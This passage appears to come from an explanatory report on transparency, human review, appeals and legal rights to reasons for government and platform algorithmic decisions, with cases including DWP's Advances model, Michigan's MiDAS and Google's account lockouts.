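Many governments now list their AI systems in public registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a 2025 count of 34 registers in the EU alone. The EU's AI Act also requires a public database of high-risk systems, but the public can't see the section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

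Public-sector AI registers reveal little about testing. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers usually described a system's purpose but rarely had fields for outside evaluation, risks or appeals. Registers with more fields often had many left blank. Das and Guha distinguish missing fields from blank ones because a government can add fields by changing the form, but someone has to make agencies fill them in.

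These gaps make it impossible to say how often public bodies run the tests described above. An agency that published nothing may have tested its model thoroughly or never tested it. The study also left out city registers such as Amsterdam's, which may be more informative.

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it and found that the entries emphasised technical descriptions and efficiency, with much less on uncertainty, staff training or the judgement that officials exercise. The paper calls this "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can learn a system exists but not enough to challenge it. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government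 AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Britain's register had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By 2026 it had 125, as *Designing transparency for government AI* reports, and government departments had met a target to publish records for all the eligible tools they had identified by March 2025. That target did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments.

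However, the number of records is a poor measure of openness. The Advances model went live in May 2022, but DWP did not publish its record until December 2025. In seventeen of the record's fields, DWP states only that it has withheld the information.

People who ask for more information usually get only part of it or none. Currie and Spring examined 51 information requests about DWP's automated fraud detection, made from 2018 onwards through one public website. DWP answered 7 in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it held no information for the other 4. It refused to release accuracy and error rates. Over seven years, it released one analysis of bias to these requesters and refused other requests for the same kind of analysis. In four cases, DWP released documents only after the requester complained to the data protection regulator.

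Test results are also harder to obtain when a system comes from a private supplier. Feathers describes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, obtained copies of government contracts for a fraud-detection product. The contracts required the supplier to run validation tests. When the group asked for the results, agencies resisted or called them proprietary or confidential. That was in 2023, but an agency could give the same answer about a newer model.

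Currie and Spring recommended that DWP put its assessments in the national register so that people wouldn't have to request them one by one. The record DWP published five months later links to the 2025 fairness analysis but gives no error rates in its section on performance.

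## Human review, appeals and the legal right to reasons

Agencies that won't publish a model's error rate often say instead that a person makes the final decision. DWP says this about its Advances model, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency said it about the model that over-selected women. Human review offers little protection unless the reviewer catches the model's mistakes. Reviewers may accept the model's output without question, a tendency called automation bias, or overrule it when it is correct.

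### How closely people follow a model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most worrying evidence, from a hiring experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. They also simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

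Participants who received no recommendations or unbiased ones chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

Because the candidates were equally good, no single recommendation was clearly a mistake. The unfairness was in the pattern of recommendations, which is hard to see in four short rounds. An official who checks requests for an advance one at a time has the same problem. She can't tell from a single file that the model refers claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as younger ones. Even a careful reviewer may miss a bias that a count by group would reveal.

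Professionals with money at stake followed the model much less. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task. Some participants worked alone. Others had a model that used gender and nationality or one that didn't, and the researchers told them which.

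Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Participants working alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model, which preferred men, favoured men.

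For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university, covering 19,545 applications. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different records and randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, an example of underspecification. But showing officers the higher of the two scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

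This is reassuring for applicants, since their places did not depend on an arbitrary choice between models. But it doesn't show that the officers could recognise a bad score, because officers who ignored the scores completely, making the model useless, would have produced the same result.

An explicit recommendation may influence judges more than a number does. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

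### Who benefits when reviewers overrule a model

Kentucky introduced a risk tool partly to jail fewer people before trial. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and releases did not increase overall. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to be harsher on Black defendants and more lenient towards the young, whom the tool rated as risky. The leniency towards the young may have been a deliberate and defensible choice.

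Overruling a model can also make decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examines bail judges in one American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so these results depend on comparisons between judges who received similar cases.

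In *Man and machine*, the successful judges were less likely than the others to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss a court date. The study included only 62 judges, so these findings are suggestive at best.

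The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases and found no significant effect on errors. Decisions made with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they were wrong about as often as decisions made without it. Following the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than unaided decisions, the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found for most overrides. *Man and machine* treats the trial as evidence against fears of automation bias in court. That is a lot to conclude from the trial, which evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*.

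### When review works

Grimon and Mills's trial in an American child protection agency gives the best evidence that people and a model can do better together. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of 4,681 reported families, the trial compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a logistic regression that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years.

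The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. They investigated about the same number of families as before, but chose them better. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with the score. Simulations suggest that an automatic rule would have done worse than the teams, who did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

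The model used only old child-welfare records, while the team also knew what the caller had just reported and could ask whether the family's circumstances had changed. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score left teams more time to discuss this information. The score helped most with complex cases.

Other child protection workers have corrected a model in similar ways. Studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that if staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had followed the model, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20%, but their judgement reduced it to 9%. In another study, hotline workers were less likely to follow the model when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

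Human review can also leave some of an AI's bias uncorrected. At a Danish job portal, recruiters who checked an AI's list of candidates raised the list's score on a measure of gender fairness from 0.699 to 0.791, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). Recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813.

These results suggest that reviewers should have information the model didn't have, enough time to use it, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has much less to add. The professionals in Gaudeul's study asked for feedback and for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An agency could also record every override and compare override rates between groups, which would have exposed the pattern in Kentucky.

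### Michigan's experiment without reviewers

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, shows what can happen to people when an agency removes all human review of automated accusations. MiDAS appears to have run on written rules and not a trained model, so it isn't evidence about machine learning.

The state launched the $47 million system in 2013 and laid off a third of the unemployment agency's staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Gilman traces many of the false accusations to the way MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other nine. MiDAS would average her earnings to $400 a week and count $400 as undeclared income in each of those nine weeks.

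MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to answer. It searched claims going back up to six years, so many of the people it accused had found work and stopped checking their accounts. The agency did not send an email or letter telling them to look. If a claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud, ended any benefits and demanded up to four times the original sum, plus interest.

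Suspected fraud rose fivefold within a year, which should have alarmed the agency because claimants' honesty was unlikely to have changed that much. But the state's income from penalties also rose, from $3 million a year to $69 million. Administrative judges repeatedly criticised the system's evidence, yet the agency kept using it for automatic fraud findings until 2015, when the agency faced a federal class action, federal government pressure and a public outcry.

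An audit of about 22,000 findings concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review, which Charette described in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), separated cases by whether staff had taken part:

| How the fraud finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. But their involvement wasn't enough to make the process acceptable, since 44% of fraud findings were still wrong.

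Michigan passed a law in 2017 that requires human involvement in fraud findings, and refunded $20.8 million. By then, the state had seized tax refunds and wages, and some people had lost their homes. Gilman gives two figures for bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000. One class action settled only in 2024, for $20 million, and claimants have since alleged that the agency broke an earlier agreement to stop automated findings.

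### Following a lockout through an appeal

An appeal can fail at several points before anyone considers whether the decision was right. Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most did not learn of the finding until after the deadline. The agency often sent letters to old addresses and left over 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

A similar case involved a private company, Google. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022), published in the New York Times, describes a San Francisco father it calls Mark. In February 2021 he photographed an infection in his son's genital area because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google closed his account and reported him.

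| What a locked-out person needs | Michigan claimants | The father in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time to respond | A message in an account that many no longer used | A notice two days after he took the pictures |
| Specific reasons | A demand for money that did not state the facts behind it | "Harmful content", without naming the pictures |
| A chance to give evidence | A questionnaire, and no hearing before the finding | A form on which he explained the medical problem |
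| A reviewer who can reverse the decision | A judge, for those who appealed in time | Google staff, who refused without explaining why |
| Access while the appeal is open | Benefits stopped at once | No email, contacts or photographs, and no phone number |

Someone who doesn't know what an accusation is based on can't tell which evidence would disprove it. Mark had to guess what he had done, but he happened to remember the medical pictures, so he could at least offer an explanation. The Michigan woman in the example above would have been worse off. If the agency had told her that it had averaged her wages, she could have sent her payslips for the first four weeks and a letter showing when the job ended. Without that reason, she could only have insisted that she was honest, as a fraudster also would.

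Missing reasons also make human review less useful. A Google employee would normally look at such a picture after the software flagged it, but could not tell from the picture alone that a nurse had requested it. That information had to come from Mark. The San Francisco police, who saw the whole account and knew the medical background, decided that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account after he sent the company the police report. It told the newspaper that it had also found a worrying family video, which the police had access to too.

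The lockout itself made it harder to clear Mark's name, because the police investigator had trouble reaching him after his phone number and email stopped working.

Google has strong reasons to search for these images, and its reports have helped to find abused children. It closed more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, according to Hill. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, more than 2,700 of those accounts would have been wrongly closed, as Mark's was. A company has to stop a suspect from sharing images while it investigates, but it could block uploads and sharing without cutting off the person's phone number, or let them download their other files.

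In the summer of 2025, the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly banned people from Instagram and Facebook, accusing some of them of child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people had contacted the BBC. Several users had appealed without success, but Meta restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied that wrongful bans had increased more generally. These cases don't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, or whether a trained model or a person was responsible.

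*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that telling people they could appeal to a human only slightly raised their trust in an AI that decides benefit claims. The finding comes from surveys of over 3,200 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision, for example for eight weeks, and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly refused more people. Benefit recipients, the people most affected, were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. The surveys measured attitudes to a hypothetical process, not whether real appeals succeed.

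### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

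The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the borrower could get no explanation from either company, since the lender doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

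The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. The case before it was easy because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Harder cases could be examined with methods from the studies of deference. An agency could report how often its staff depart from the model, and show them different scores for similar cases, as the admissions experiment did. If staff almost never disagreed with the model, it would be hard to believe the agency's claim that they make the decisions.

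In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in 2026.

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. This describes useful review better than Article 22 of the GDPR does, but a law can't ensure that a tired official will notice a mistake. The experiments also suggest that awareness alone is not enough, since Gaudeul's participants knew that their model discriminated and still shifted towards its preferences.

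These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Britain has moved in the opposite direction from the SCHUFA judgment. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement,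 and ministers can make rules about what that means.

In Britain, these safeguards don't apply to a person wrongly locked out if an official's quick approval counts as meaningful human involvement. People also can't use the rights if they don't know a model was involved, as Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, gives EU users more specific rights when a platform closes their account. The platform must give them a statement of reasons that includes the facts and the rule it relied on and whether it used automated means. It must also offer a free internal complaint process in which qualified staff supervise the decisions. An EU user in Mark's position could therefore demand a fuller reason than "harmful content", though the law doesn't guarantee that staff will believe the user's explanation.

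### What counts as a reason

In the leading European case on explanations, a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her data.

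The court ruled that giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It suggested that the agency might meet the standard by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can check against the real model.

American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that these rules apply even if their model is too complex for them to understand. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation,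 so it would remain if a later administration withdrew that advice.

This duty is useful but requires less than it seems to. The regulator's official commentary allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without stating whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time or how much longer would have been enough. The commentary also allows more than one method of picking the main reasons from a score, so two lenders could use the same model and give an applicant different reasons. An applicant would learn more about what to correct under the Dun & Bradstreet standard.

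Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously harms someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, the right applies even if a person made the final decision. Lawyers could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU postponed that classification too.

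Even after 2027, the right will not cover many of the lockouts described so far. The high-risk list leaves out checks that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at login. Its credit scoring entry excludes models that detect financial fraud, and spam filters aren't on the list. A welfare fraud model probably falls under the public benefits entry if officials use it to reduce or withdraw payments, though an agency might argue that its model only selects cases for checking.

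### Three challenges to secret scores

American courts have mostly approached the question through due process, the constitutional requirement that the state treat people fairly before taking away their liberty or property. In 2016, Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge should not have considered his COMPAS score at sentencing because the tool's owner kept the calculation secret. The court rejected his argument and allowed judges to use such scores as long as the scores don't decide the sentence, but it required written warnings about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the ruling still stands in Wisconsin.

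The court relied heavily on the judge's freedom to disregard the score. An earlier Indiana judgment, Malenchik, did the same, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains. Later research only weakly supports this reasoning. Judges often overrule scores, but in the study of bail decisions most of them did so badly. The Wisconsin court also thought it mattered that Loomis could check the answers his score was based on. Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, found a wrong answer but couldn't show that it had changed his score.

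Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret statistical model, made by the company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers over low scores. In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out the teachers' due process claim, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had told them that it couldn't recalculate one person's score, since it would have to rerun the analysis for everyone and other teachers' scores might change. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

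The two cases are hard to reconcile by their stakes alone, since prison is worse than losing a job. One difference is that the Wisconsin judges had the whole case before them, while the Houston teachers argued that they could lose their jobs because of the score itself. The Houston ruling was also a preliminary one by a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

In February 2020, the district court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined residents' tax, work, benefits and other records from many government bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the state did not appeal. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim. But the state had refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, and without knowing how the model worked, the court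 could not check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. Residents were not automatically told that the system had flagged them, so they could hardly defend themselves.

### Who decides what stays secret

Companies and public bodies sometimes have good reasons to keep a model secret, but courts have increasingly refused to let the model's owner alone decide whether secrecy is justified.

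In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The woman might therefore never see the formula herself. The Houston court, by contrast, said that an algorithm could remain secret, but that the district might then have to stop using it to dismiss people.

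An agency can guard against fraudsters without withholding every reason. If it refuses a claim because it thinks the claimant's landlord's address doesn't exist, telling her so reveals little that would help a fraudster, and she may be able to correct the address. The agency may still need to withhold a reason while it investigates a gang, and a judge could review that decision in private.

Britain has no such check on the 17 fields that DWP withheld from its published record of the Advances model. When a department uses the crime-prevention exemption to refuse an ordinary information request, the requester can complain to the regulator. The transparency register allows the same exemption but gives no right to complain, and Selman warned that departments could end up "marking their own homework".
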